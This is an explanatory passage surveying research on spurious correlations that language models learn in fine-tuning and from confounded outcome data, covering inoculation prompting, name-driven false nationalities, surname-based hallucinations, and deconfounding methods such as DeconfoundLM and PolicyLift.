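In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, on restaurant reviews. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with a list of the subjects it mentioned, such as "food" or "ambiance", which made the pattern easier to learn. They reversed the pattern in the test reviews.

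The model learned the correlation, and its accuracy on the reversed reviews was clearly lower than that of a model fine-tuned on reviews without the planted link. This experiment is harsher than the one on Yelp because no training example broke the pattern. The fine-tuning data gave the model no basis for choosing between the praise in a review and the mention of ambiance, so only its earlier training could favour the right answer.

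#### Stating the correlation in the prompt

Wichers and colleagues then tried inoculation prompting. They left the biased reviews unchanged but added a sentence to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They removed the sentence for the test. The best version of this prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, and even the worst did substantially better than training on the original prompts and telling the model at test time to disregard the categories.

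Their explanation is that a model changes less in training when the prompt already makes it behave as the data require. They express this roughly as

r_after − r_before = k (r_data − r_prompt).

Here r is how strongly the model relies on the unwanted cue. r_before and r_after are its values on an ordinary prompt before and after training, r_data is the level that the training data reward, and r_prompt is the level that the added sentence produces before training. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts.

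For example, suppose training pushes the model toward a reliance of 100, and the untrained model has a reliance of 10 with an ordinary prompt and 80 with the added sentence. If k is 1, training with the sentence raises the model's reliance with the ordinary prompt by 20, to 30, while training without it raises that reliance to 100. The experimental results fit this idea. Among the prompts tested, the more strongly a prompt made the untrained model use the ambiance cue, the better it protected the model from learning to rely on that cue in training, with a correlation of 0.90.

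Inoculation worked much less well when the prompt linked high ratings to food or to the irrelevant category "shoe size" instead of describing the actual correlation, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Inoculation again did better than the alternatives in a second experiment, where the planted correlation involved food and the reviews came without a list of subjects.

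This method doesn't need counterfactual examples or confounder labels, but a developer still has to know about the correlation to describe it. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated model after training to expect higher ratings for ambiance, it relied on the cue more than a model trained without the added sentence.

#### Training a model to agree with itself

People who use a model often do not know about correlations planted in it, so a remedy that does not require describing the problem would be more convenient. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested one candidate, consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers across repeated attempts or different versions of a prompt. This method usually does not need people to supply correct answers because it trains the model on its own outputs.

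Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-OSS-20B, on the same kind of restaurant data. In the 2,019 training reviews, ambiance was correlated with positive ratings. They then tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. On average, the models still followed the pattern for 40.3% of these reviews. The study left out runs in which the problem did not appear, so this figure is not a fair estimate of how often fine-tuning has this effect. It also probably includes some ordinary rating mistakes.

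Consistency training had no reliable effect on the models' reliance on ambiance, which fell in 86 of 173 runs, almost exactly half. Two methods had larger average effects, but in opposite directions. Training a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue in the prompt reduced the reliance by 13.2 percentage points, while applying the same idea to the model's internal activity increased it by 9.5 points. Each method had 20 runs with widely varying results, so either difference could be due to chance.

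The two 70-billion-parameter models did better. Their reliance on ambiance fell in nine of ten runs, by an average of 25.5 points. But Africa and Mani ran each combination of model and method only once at this size, so they treat these results as exploratory.

The weak results make sense because most consistency methods, unlike FAST, don't involve prompting for counterfactual outputs or discarding those with the wrong attribute. A model that has learned to give high ratings to reviews that mention ambiance may do so every time, and training it to produce consistent outputs does not discourage this.

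### From rating reviews to writing them

The ambiance experiments show that even models with billions of parameters can learn a planted correlation during fine-tuning, but they do not test control of generated text. A model that rates a review only has to interpret the review, with no request that competes with the context. All the models tested were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may rely less on such correlations.

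The results matter indirectly for text generation because developers use similar models to filter training examples and score outputs. A judge that associates ambiance with praise could mislead a generator the same way the biased sentiment classifier probably did in the Yelp experiment.

Wichers and colleagues also ran a small experiment on text generation. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, answer about 1,700 user instructions in a playful, brief style. They then fine-tuned the same model on these answers, treating playfulness as the wanted trait and brevity as the unwanted one. The model learned both traits from neutral training prompts. When the training prompts asked for a brief response, it learned almost as much playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

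The method failed to teach empathy without playfulness. Asking for playful responses during training kept the model from becoming more playful in general, but it also kept the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway, so the prompt already produced some of the empathy that the training was supposed to teach. GPT-4.1 mini, which scored the answers, may also associate the two traits. Every training answer had both traits, so the experiment tested whether the method could separate traits that always appeared together, not whether the model could follow requests for unusual combinations.

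## Experiments linking learned correlations to false statements

Learned correlations can lead a model to make false statements, for example about where someone comes from. This differs from problems such as an overlong headline or an unrequested restaurant review, which can still be accurate. Researchers have studied these false statements in summarization, where the input contains the correct fact, and in question answering, where the model has to rely on memory.

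### Nationalities guessed from names

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested whether a person's name can override the nationality given in an article. They collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies of people from 15 countries, each stating the person's nationality. They then replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged.

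One input paragraph describes Antoine Richard, a former French sprinter who won several national titles. When researchers changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara, a version of BART trained to summarise news wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The paragraph doesn't mention Tokyo or his parents. Since only the name had changed, it must have prompted the claim.

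| Origin of the new name | False nationality, BART | False nationality, PEGASUS | Correct guess from the name alone, BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 55% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35% |

The two middle columns give the share of summaries that stated the nationality associated with the new name instead of the nationality given in the article. For the last column, Ladhak and colleagues had BART complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" before any training on summaries. The more easily a model could guess a country from names, the more often its summaries gave that country falsely. The rank correlation across the 15 countries was about 0.8 for both models, which suggests that the link between names and nationalities came from pretraining.

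The new names belonged to notable people, so the models might have memorized facts about them. To check this, the team repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The rate of false nationalities was 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese names, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French. Memorized facts about particular people therefore can't explain the pattern.

PEGASUS made fewer of these errors, probably because it copied more. On average, it copied eight or nine consecutive tokens from the article at a time, while BART copied about two. BART's overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7% when developers trained only small added modules and left its original parameters unchanged, even though this version copied slightly less. Asian names still had the highest error rate. *AdvSumm* (2025) later reduced BART's errors for Asian names with adversarial training, which exposes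 a model to inputs altered to provoke mistakes, but errors rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

### Invented people and informative surnames

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the correlation in the training data, which the name experiment had kept fixed while changing the input. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people, and on questions and answers about half of those people.

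Wang and colleagues assigned each surname a value for an attribute, such as a birth city. Each person received their surname's value with probability ρ and a random value otherwise. The researchers raised ρ from 0, where surname and attribute are unrelated, to 0.9, where roughly nine in ten people with a given surname share the same value. Every training statement was true of the invented person it described, so the results can't be due to errors in the data.

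Wang and colleagues changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training data and asked the models where these new people were born. Because the new people were not in the training data, the right response was to admit ignorance. As ρ rose, the models increasingly gave the city that matched the surname. The paper plots how often this happened at each correlation strength but does not give the values.

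#### Why the detectors missed the guesses

Several of the tested detectors, including perplexity, treat uncertainty as a warning sign. This works when the surname is uncorrelated with the answer, but a strong correlation leads the model to favour one answer, which makes it less uncertain.

To calculate the effect for an ideal model, suppose there are 200 equally likely cities, each with a one-word name. The table gives the probability of the best guess about a stranger and the resulting perplexity. A perfectly remembered fact would have a probability of 100% and a perplexity of 1.

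| Strength of the correlation (ρ) | Probability of the best guess | Perplexity of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 50.25% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 90.05% | 1.1 |

When ρ is 0.9, a guess looks almost the same as a recalled fact. Real models also recall facts imperfectly, which makes the two even harder to separate. In the experiment, detection got steadily worse as ρ rose, both for models trained from scratch and for SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model that the team trained further on data about the invented people.

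Linear probes also failed. These are simple classifiers that try to distinguish supported from unsupported answers using the model's internal activity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers an explanation based on tests of LLaMA-3-8B. Errors caused by a strong association with the subject produce internal signals about as strong as those of correct answers, so a probe that detects whether the model has recalled something about a subject will miss them. These errors made up 14% of answers about well-known subjects and 1% of answers about the most obscure ones.

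#### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Wang and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. When the correlations were stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about people from the training data. Models with about a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

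Nearly all the lost accuracy on known people came from unnecessary refusals, and wrong answers about them were very rare. The models therefore relied on the surname when they did not know a fact, but it seldom overrode a fact they had learned. However, each person appeared in 50 descriptions, and a model may remember a fact less reliably if it has seen it only once or twice.

#### A proof about confidence

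Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for kernel regression, a method that predicts an example's label from its similarity to training examples. There are two labels, +1 and −1. In one region of the data, 99% of examples have the label +1, so the average label is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

In another region, the two labels are equally common and the average is 0. A simple detector would flag predictions close to 0 as guesses. With enough training data, predictions for new examples in the first region approach 0.98, so no fixed threshold below 0.98 will flag them. The proof extends to very wide neural networks under certain assumptions. A model that only memorised its training examples would be easy to check but could not make predictions for new examples.

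In this setting, though, the confident guess is correct for 99% of new examples. The model's confidence is justified as an estimate of how likely the answer is, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned anything about this person. The guess does harm when the person is an exception or when a reader takes it for a known fact.

### Confident errors in large models

Researchers cannot adjust ρ in real training data, so Wang and colleagues instead measured how often the names and terms in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQA, ten times each. Answers more strongly linked to the question were more consistent across the ten attempts, and the models rated them with greater confidence. For the two smaller models, most detectors did barely better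 than chance on the most strongly linked answers.

In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between Wikipedia articles that mention "computer scientist" and those that mention the ACM is 0.0785 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, it is 0.0099, about an eighth as much.

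This evidence is weaker than that from the surname experiment because nobody changed the strength of the link. Wang and colleagues measured it for correct and incorrect answers alike, and claims about things that often appear together are frequently true, so some of the extra confidence may be justified. Two other studies connect such links to errors. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that ChatGPT's wrong answers tended to be better known than the correct ones or more closely associated with the question.

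*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) compared pairs of facts whose wording is mostly the same but whose answers differ. The rate at which the common fact displaced the rare one followed

R = α log(P/P_c),

where P is how many times more common the first fact is, P_c is the ratio at which errors begin, and α sets how fast they increase. Every doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. The rate also rose with the size of the model, so larger models were more prone to this error.

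### Sentence patterns that suggest a subject

A correlation can also involve the form of a question. When Wang and colleagues linked certain question templates to the profession attribute, detection and refusal again got worse. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a similar link between grammar and subject area.

The team took pairs of related items from a database based on Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. For each type of relation, they chose a different grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of word types such as verb, adverb and noun. They deliberately kept the wording vague. In the sentences about countries, for example, the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. The team fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on about 21,600 examples and had them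 complete the sentences.

The next table shows accuracy with the usual pattern for a pair, followed by accuracy with a pattern from another subject area.

| Model size | Training wording | Words of opposite meaning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% / 42% | 90% / 41% | 53% / 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% / 51% | 90% / 49% | 75% / 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% / 40% | 93% / 56% | 84% / 50% |

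With the training wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Replacing key words with their opposites made little difference as long as the usual pattern remained. With random words in that pattern, accuracy was only 13% to 24%, so grammar alone was not enough.

These results show clearly that the models learned the link, but not every answer counted as wrong is a false statement. Because the wording is vague, the pattern is the main clue to which relation the sentence is about. Given Catalonia in the pattern that had come to represent "what kind of thing is this?", the model wrote "province", which is arguably a reasonable answer but was marked wrong because the expected answer was Spain. For Tarn-et-Garonne, a French administrative area named after two rivers, it wrote "river", which is false.

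Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using prompt templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training instructions. In a tweet sentiment task, they replaced key words in the templates with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% with templates they classed as familiar and 48% with the others. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, but stayed at 33% for Llama-4-Maverick. On news summaries, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 81% to 38%, but that score measures overlap with a reference summary, not whether the summary is true.

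Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they can't tell whether those models were trained on FlanV2. Their way of choosing familiar templates is also a problem. They classed a template as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as unfamiliar if it failed. A model that handles some templates poorly for any reason would then do worse on the unfamiliar ones, even if it had learned no link between grammar and subject. The experiment with the vague sentences avoids this problem because the team set the patterns in advance. Neither experiment included reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

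### When a correlation leads to a falsehood

Professional judges found false claims in fewer than 1% of the search ads in Chai and colleagues' study, whichever model wrote them. This is probably partly because the web page supplied the facts, while the models in the surname experiment had to rely on what they learned in training. Supplying the facts isn't always enough, since BART contradicted the correct nationality given in the biographies. The type of model doesn't explain the difference between the ads and the biographies, because Chai and colleagues also used a version of BART.

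Whether a learned correlation leads to false statements probably depends on the kind of correlation. A model that predicts a person's nationality from their name makes a false statement when the prediction is wrong. For the ad model, the web page helped predict the type of appeal an ad would use, and choosing the wrong type doesn't make an ad untrue. When that model answered a request for a location with the name of a chair, it ignored the request but made no false claim.

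The training examples may also have contributed. BART learned to summarise from XSum, a noisy collection of news summaries, and models trained on it often add unsupported details. Ladhak and colleagues found fewer false nationalities after training BART on two cleaner collections. They also altered the biographies so that the name and the stated nationality conflicted. The ad judges, in contrast, rated ads for ordinary web pages, where such conflicts are probably rare.

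Newer models can still give the wrong answer when the prompt contains the deciding information. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein because texts so often mention him together with that theory. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% without web search. The models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

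Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a formula in which the odds of the tempting answer are at least roughly the ratio of the two associations' frequencies in the training data. But their derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which is close to assuming the error they are trying to explain. The lowest error rates show that some current models usually use the deciding fact.

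They also tested everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. On 500 questions with misleading cues like this, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

A comparable test for ads would change a fact that the type of business helps predict. Researchers could take a retailer's page that offers free delivery, replace the offer with a delivery charge, and count how often the model still advertises free delivery.

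## Learning from past clicks

Models that imitate existing texts can pick up spurious correlations from them. Companies often want texts that also get results, such as headlines that attract clicks or titles that bring in bookings. They can train a model on records of how earlier texts performed, but these records introduce a second source of spurious correlation. A text may have done well because of a low price, a famous brand or a busy day, and the model may learn to associate that success with the wording.

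*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of titles for Airbnb listings. Listings with "affordable" in the title might get more bookings simply because they are cheaper. A model trained on these booking records could then advertise a luxury riverside property as an "Affordable log chalet".

Suppose a site has 500 cheap listings with a booking rate of 60% and 500 luxury listings with a rate of 20%, regardless of their titles. Hosts use the word "affordable" for 400 of the cheap listings and 50 of the luxury ones. The booking rate is then 56% for listings with the word and 27% for those without it. The word seems to double bookings even though it has no effect. Price is the confounder, so the difference disappears among listings of the same price.

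*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) points out that training a model to imitate the successful texts in a dataset produces texts correlated with success, when the developer wants texts that cause it. Preference training has the same weakness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn of confounding by characteristics of the users who supply the preferences. Le, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, find that DPO inherits bias from confounders such as topic, style and users' goals.

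### Separating an ad's wording from its brand

Researchers studied this problem in advertising before large language models were common. *Interpretable Neural Architectures for Attributing an Ad's Performance to its Writing Style* (Pryzant, Sone and Basu, 2018) studies which phrases make people click on a search ad, regardless of the advertiser. A well-known shoe brand may get many clicks with any wording, and other advertisers can't copy its name.

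They collected about 118,000 search ads for clothes, jobs and property. They calculated each ad's click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) over 90 days. They then selected pairs of ads with the same web page and target audience, one from the top 2.5% by click-through rate and the other from the bottom 2.5%.

Pryzant and colleagues used two methods to find effective phrases while controlling for the brand. The first trains a neural network to predict an ad's success from its text. Another part of the network predicts the brand from the same internal representation, and training changes the representation to make the brand harder to predict. The second method predicts success from the brand alone, then uses the text to improve the prediction, so phrases get credit only for what the brand does not explain. The methods extend earlier ones from *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction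 for Interpretable Social Science* (Pryzant, Shen and colleagues, 2018), which looked for words in product descriptions that predicted sales while controlling for the seller.

For the clothing ads, the name of a fashion retailer appeared in 23% of the words and phrases that an ordinary regression selected. Giving the regression the brand as an additional input reduced this only to 19%, while the two new methods reduced it to 8.5% and 6.5%. Across all three industries, successful phrases included "official site" and "plus free shipping", while vague embellishments were associated with failure.

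However, some of the retailer names may have been effective. Both ads in a pair led to the same page, which should already have balanced most differences between brands. If a name still predicted success, it may be because ads with the name did better than ads for the same page without it. Removing such names makes sense for general writing advice but could discard information useful to the retailer.

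The names of popular products also scored well, because the study controlled for brand but not for what the ad was selling. Pryzant and colleagues note that their approach "only controls for the confounders it is given". They found that the selected phrases agreed with industry advice but did not test new ads containing them.

### The "Happy Monday" test

Loghmani tested whether a text generator would learn from a confounded outcome, using posts from Academia Stack Exchange, a website for questions about academic life. Each answer on the site has a score based on users' votes. Developers can use these scores as free preference data by assuming that the higher-scored of two answers is better.

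But votes also depend on how many people visit the site. Questions and answers posted on Mondays had higher average scores than those posted on Fridays. Views per question rose and fell with the scores, which suggests that Monday's advantage came more from heavier traffic than from better writing.

Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer in the training data. The voters had never seen this greeting, so it could not have affected their votes. SmolLM2-Instruct, a small language model with 360 million parameters, first learned to imitate answers to 5,000 questions (supervised fine-tuning). It then trained with DPO on 11,886 pairs of answers, with the higher-scored answer in each pair marked as preferred. The next table shows how often each word appeared when the model answered 3,000 new questions.

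| Stage of training | Outputs with "Happy" | Outputs with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made "Happy" about as common as Monday answers were in the data, roughly one in seven. DPO then made it more common, even though Monday answers scored higher only slightly more often than other answers. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer scored higher 958 times and lower 887 times (52% to 48%). If the weekday made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

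The mathematics of DPO explains how such a small advantage can have a visible effect. A setting called β limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and smaller values allow more change. If the greeting were the only relevant difference between the answers, an ideal DPO run would multiply the odds of writing it by

(958/887)^(1/β).

Loghmani set β to 0.1, so the factor is 1.08 to the tenth power, or about 2.2. This would raise the share of outputs with the greeting from 13.7% to about 26%, somewhat more than the 21.2% measured for "Happy".

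The full greeting probably spread less than the word "Happy" did. "Monday" increased by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for "Happy", so many of the additional outputs with "Happy" must have lacked "Monday". The experiment also had no comparison run in which a greeting was added to answers from a day with average scores. Such a run would show how much of the increase came from the votes and how much from other effects of DPO on the model's style.

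### Training on ordinary records or on A/B tests

Confounded records can still contain useful information. To measure how much, Loghmani needed cases where the better text was known, and found them in the thousands of A/B tests that the news site Upworthy had run to compare headlines for the same story.

Loghmani trained two kinds of predictor. The experimental version learned from 24,842 pairs of headlines to predict which headline in a pair had the higher click-through rate. Both headlines in each pair came from the same A/B test, and the difference between their click-through rates was statistically significant.

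For the observational version, Loghmani kept only one random headline from each test in the training set, as if the site had published no others. This predictor learned to estimate the click-through rate of a single headline. Both versions used Pythia language models to turn headlines into numbers, and only a simple final layer learned from the click data.

The test was to rank the headlines in 8,387 new pairs from A/B tests. Loghmani reports the result as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here measures how well the predictor distinguishes the more successful headlines from the less successful ones. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

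With the largest Pythia model (12 billion parameters), the AUC was 0.82 after training on experimental data and 0.74 after training on observational data. Larger models did better with both kinds of data, but the gap stayed about the same.

The model trained on ordinary records scored well above chance, but the 0.08 gap between the observational and experimental versions doesn't isolate the effect of confounding. The observational version had only about 26% as many training headlines. It was also trained to predict a rate, while the experimental version was trained on the same kind of comparison that the test required. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same number of headlines.

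Real company records could also be more misleading than these. Loghmani randomly chose which headline to keep, while an editor would usually publish the one that seemed most promising. An editor who saved the most dramatic headlines for the biggest stories would create a correlation between drama and clicks that random selection avoids.

#### Why stronger regularisation helped

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Loghmani used a common form that adds a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, so the predictor can respond strongly only to patterns with enough support in the data.

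Developers normally choose λ, the strength of the regularisation penalty, by testing the predictor on records held back from training. On held-back observational records, the 12-billion-parameter model had the smallest error with a λ of 18,000, but it ranked the A/B pairs best with a λ of 50,000. Other model sizes also needed a higher λ for ranking than for predicting rates, and larger models generally needed a higher λ than smaller ones.

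Loghmani attributes this difference to confounding. Upworthy's average click-through rate varied considerably from month to month, and the training and held-back records shared this pattern. A predictor that learned which topics were in the news during months with high click-through rates would do well on both. That knowledge helps little in choosing between two headlines for the same story, because both headlines ran at the same time. The predictions followed the monthly pattern less closely at the penalty that was best for ranking, which is consistent with this explanation.

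However, predicting a click-through rate and ranking two headlines are different tasks, so their best penalties might differ even without confounding. The finding is also hard to apply, because a company needs some A/B results to discover that 50,000 works better than 18,000, and the reason for using old records was that it might have none.

### Subtracting the confounder's effect

Loghmani proposes a method called DeconfoundLM for companies that know what the confounder is. It assumes that the recorded outcome r, such as a booking rate, is a sum:

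r = g(y, x) + h(z) + ε.

The first term is the effect of the text y in its context x, the second is the effect of the confounder z, and ε is random noise. DeconfoundLM estimates h(z) and subtracts it from every recorded outcome. A reward model then learns to predict the remainder, and reinforcement learning trains the generator to write texts with high predicted rewards. For holiday listings, the method would estimate how much a low price adds to bookings and subtract that amount before scoring the title.

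DeconfoundLM allows for the confounder's effect on the true reward, which some other methods assume is zero. That assumption may be reasonable when the confounder is the length of a chatbot's answer, but not when it is price, which affects bookings.

#### A simulation with sports headlines

To test the method, Loghmani needed data in which the true effect of the wording was known. The simulation used real sports articles from Microsoft News with invented outcomes. A headline's quality was its sentiment score s, where a higher score means more positive wording, and the confounder was a popularity score p. The outcome was

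r = s + 0.1p + noise.

In the first version, popularity was unrelated to sentiment. It was 1, 2 or 3, plus noise, for headlines that mentioned a team from the West Coast, the centre of the United States or the East Coast, respectively. The second, "entangled" version added a sentiment term, −10.5s, to popularity. This represents a situation where sad events attract large audiences and also have gloomy headlines.

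The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 generated headlines and how many of them mentioned an East Coast team. A high number of mentions suggests that the model learned to favor what is popular.

| Reward used in training | Unrelated: sentiment / mentions | Entangled: sentiment / mentions |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 0.476 / 613 | 0.476 / 613 |
| True sentiment with noise | 0.881 / 466 | 0.881 / 466 |
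| Recorded outcome | 0.727 / 1,190 | 0.493 / 1,119 |
| Recorded outcome, with popularity in the input text | 0.802 / 544 | 0.494 / 845 |
| Recorded outcome, with popularity in the final layer | 0.822 / 499 | 0.521 / 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 / 531 | 0.850 / 490 |

When popularity was unrelated to sentiment, ordinary reinforcement learning on the recorded outcome still made the headlines much more positive, but it nearly doubled the mentions of East Coast teams. Giving the reward model the popularity score reduced both problems, and DeconfoundLM's results were closest to those of training on the true sentiment.

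In the entangled version, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing, with a sentiment of 0.493 compared with 0.850 for DeconfoundLM. Substituting the popularity formula into the outcome shows why. If R stands for the team's region, then, leaving out the noise,

r = s + 0.1(R − 10.5s) = 0.1R − 0.05s.

The recorded outcomes no longer show the positive effect of sentiment. Suppose two headlines mention the same team, one with a sentiment of 0.1 and the other 0.9. The more cheerful wording should raise the second headline's outcome by 0.8 relative to the first, but its recorded outcome is 0.04 lower because its story is less popular. A reward model trained on such records would not learn to favour cheerful headlines. Subtracting 0.1p from each outcome leaves s plus noise, which recovers the effect of sentiment.

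The reward models' predictions show the same thing. On held-back headlines in the entangled version, their correlation with sentiment was −0.06 for the ordinary reward model and 0.80 for DeconfoundLM.

#### Estimating how much to subtract

DeconfoundLM has to estimate the coefficient, 0.1, from the data. Simply comparing popular and unpopular stories would underestimate it in the entangled version, because the popular stories also have gloomier headlines, which lower the outcome.

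Loghmani used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by changing the confounder. The team's region is an example. East Coast teams are two points more popular than West Coast teams, for reasons unrelated to sentiment. If their average outcome is 0.2 higher, each point of popularity must add 0.1.

It is less obvious why giving the reward model the popularity score failed in the entangled version, since the headline and its popularity together contained enough information to learn the formula s + 0.1p. A likely reason is that when sentiment rose, popularity usually fell by enough to leave the outcome nearly unchanged, so the model could predict the outcome fairly well without learning either effect. The reward model was also trained for only one pass over its data. Similarly, in the 2018 ad study, a regression with the brand as an extra input still selected many retailer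 names.

#### What the method assumes

In the simulation, DeconfoundLM had the exact popularity score of every story. In practice, a developer has to identify the confounder, measure it and find a suitable way to estimate its effect. Loghmani assumes that every confounder is recorded and that the effects of the text and the confounder add up. If a good title increased bookings by 10% at any price, the effects would multiply, and subtracting the confounder's effect would not separate them correctly.

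The confounder must also be something the text does not change. In the simulation's formula, popularity depends on the headline's sentiment. Loghmani interprets this as a sad event causing both the gloomy headline and the large audience. But the formula would be the same if the gloomy headline attracted the audience. Popularity would then be part of how the headline works, so subtracting its effect would be a mistake, and ordinary reinforcement learning would correctly estimate no benefit from a cheerful headline. The records alone can't show which interpretation is correct.

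This difficulty is one reason Loghmani evaluated the method on invented outcomes instead of the Upworthy data. Upworthy's click-through rates may have varied by month because the audience changed, which would be confounding. But they may also have varied because new editors joined and wrote better headlines, in which case removing the monthly differences would remove some of the effect of good writing.

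The results also don't show whether the more positive headlines still matched their articles. A cheerful headline about a heavy defeat could score highly. A later workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* adds a comparison with ODIN, a method that separates known irrelevant features from the reward. In the entangled setting, DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than ODIN and the other methods tested.

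### Choosing a strategy instead of a text

Overlap is also a problem, because almost every text in a company's records is unique. PolicyLift, which Schweisthal and colleagues introduced in October 2026, deals with this by comparing groups of similar texts. It requires records of contexts, texts and outcomes, as well as access to the system that wrote the texts. It has three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the recorded texts into a few groups, which can be thought of as writing strategies. In the main experiments there were eight. Training favours groups that help predict the outcome, occur in many kinds of context and are not too rare.
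2. A second model estimates the outcome of each strategy in each context. PolicyLift then picks the best one, considering only strategies that the old system uses at least 3% of the time in that context.
3. The old system writes texts for the new context until one of them belongs to the chosen strategy.

For instance, the groups might be headlines that summarise a story and headlines that withhold a detail to arouse curiosity. If the records suggest that withholding a detail works better for surprising stories, PolicyLift samples headlines for such a story from the old system until it gets one that does so.

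The third stage uses the old system to write the texts because a new model trained to write in the chosen strategy might produce texts unlike those in the records, and their success would be unknown. With the old system, the texts within each strategy have the same distribution as before. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the expected improvement from choosing better strategies then carries over to the finished texts. In a simulation with large differences between the items within each strategy, repeated sampling improved on the old system's outcome by 0.62, while three other ways of producing an item from the chosen strategy made the outcome worse by 2.0 to 2.2.

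Repeated sampling can be slow. A strategy that the old system uses 10% of the time takes ten attempts on average, and one at the 3% limit takes about 33. For one benchmark, Schweisthal and colleagues stopped after 20 attempts and used another ordinary output instead. With this cap, a strategy at the 3% limit would fail to appear 54% of the time.

#### Results with simulated readers

The most realistic test used OfflinePrompts, a public benchmark in which the language model Mistral 7B writes a sentence about a film for a particular user. A reward simulator trained on real users' ratings estimates how well the sentence suits that user. PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. Two methods that were also given the prompt behind each sentence scored 0.227 and 0.268, and the second method's score varied widely between runs.

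The headline test was less convincing. GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote headlines for excerpts from Upworthy articles. The simulated reward depended on whether the headline's strategy suited the article's topic and tone, and the best and worst strategies differed by 1.15. PolicyLift raised the average reward by 0.048, while sorting the headlines into random groups raised it by 0.040. The margins of error overlap, so the learned strategies may have added little. Training the groups only to predict the outcome, without balancing them across contexts, reduced the improvement to 0.006.

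The headline test was also easier than the task would be in practice, because the learning methods received numerical features in addition to the texts. These features contained noisy information about each headline's strategy and exact information about the type of article.

#### The assumption of no hidden confounding

PolicyLift does not detect or remove hidden confounders. Schweisthal and colleagues assume conditional ignorability, meaning that nothing outside the recorded context influences both the choice of text and its success. The simulated tests satisfy this assumption by design.

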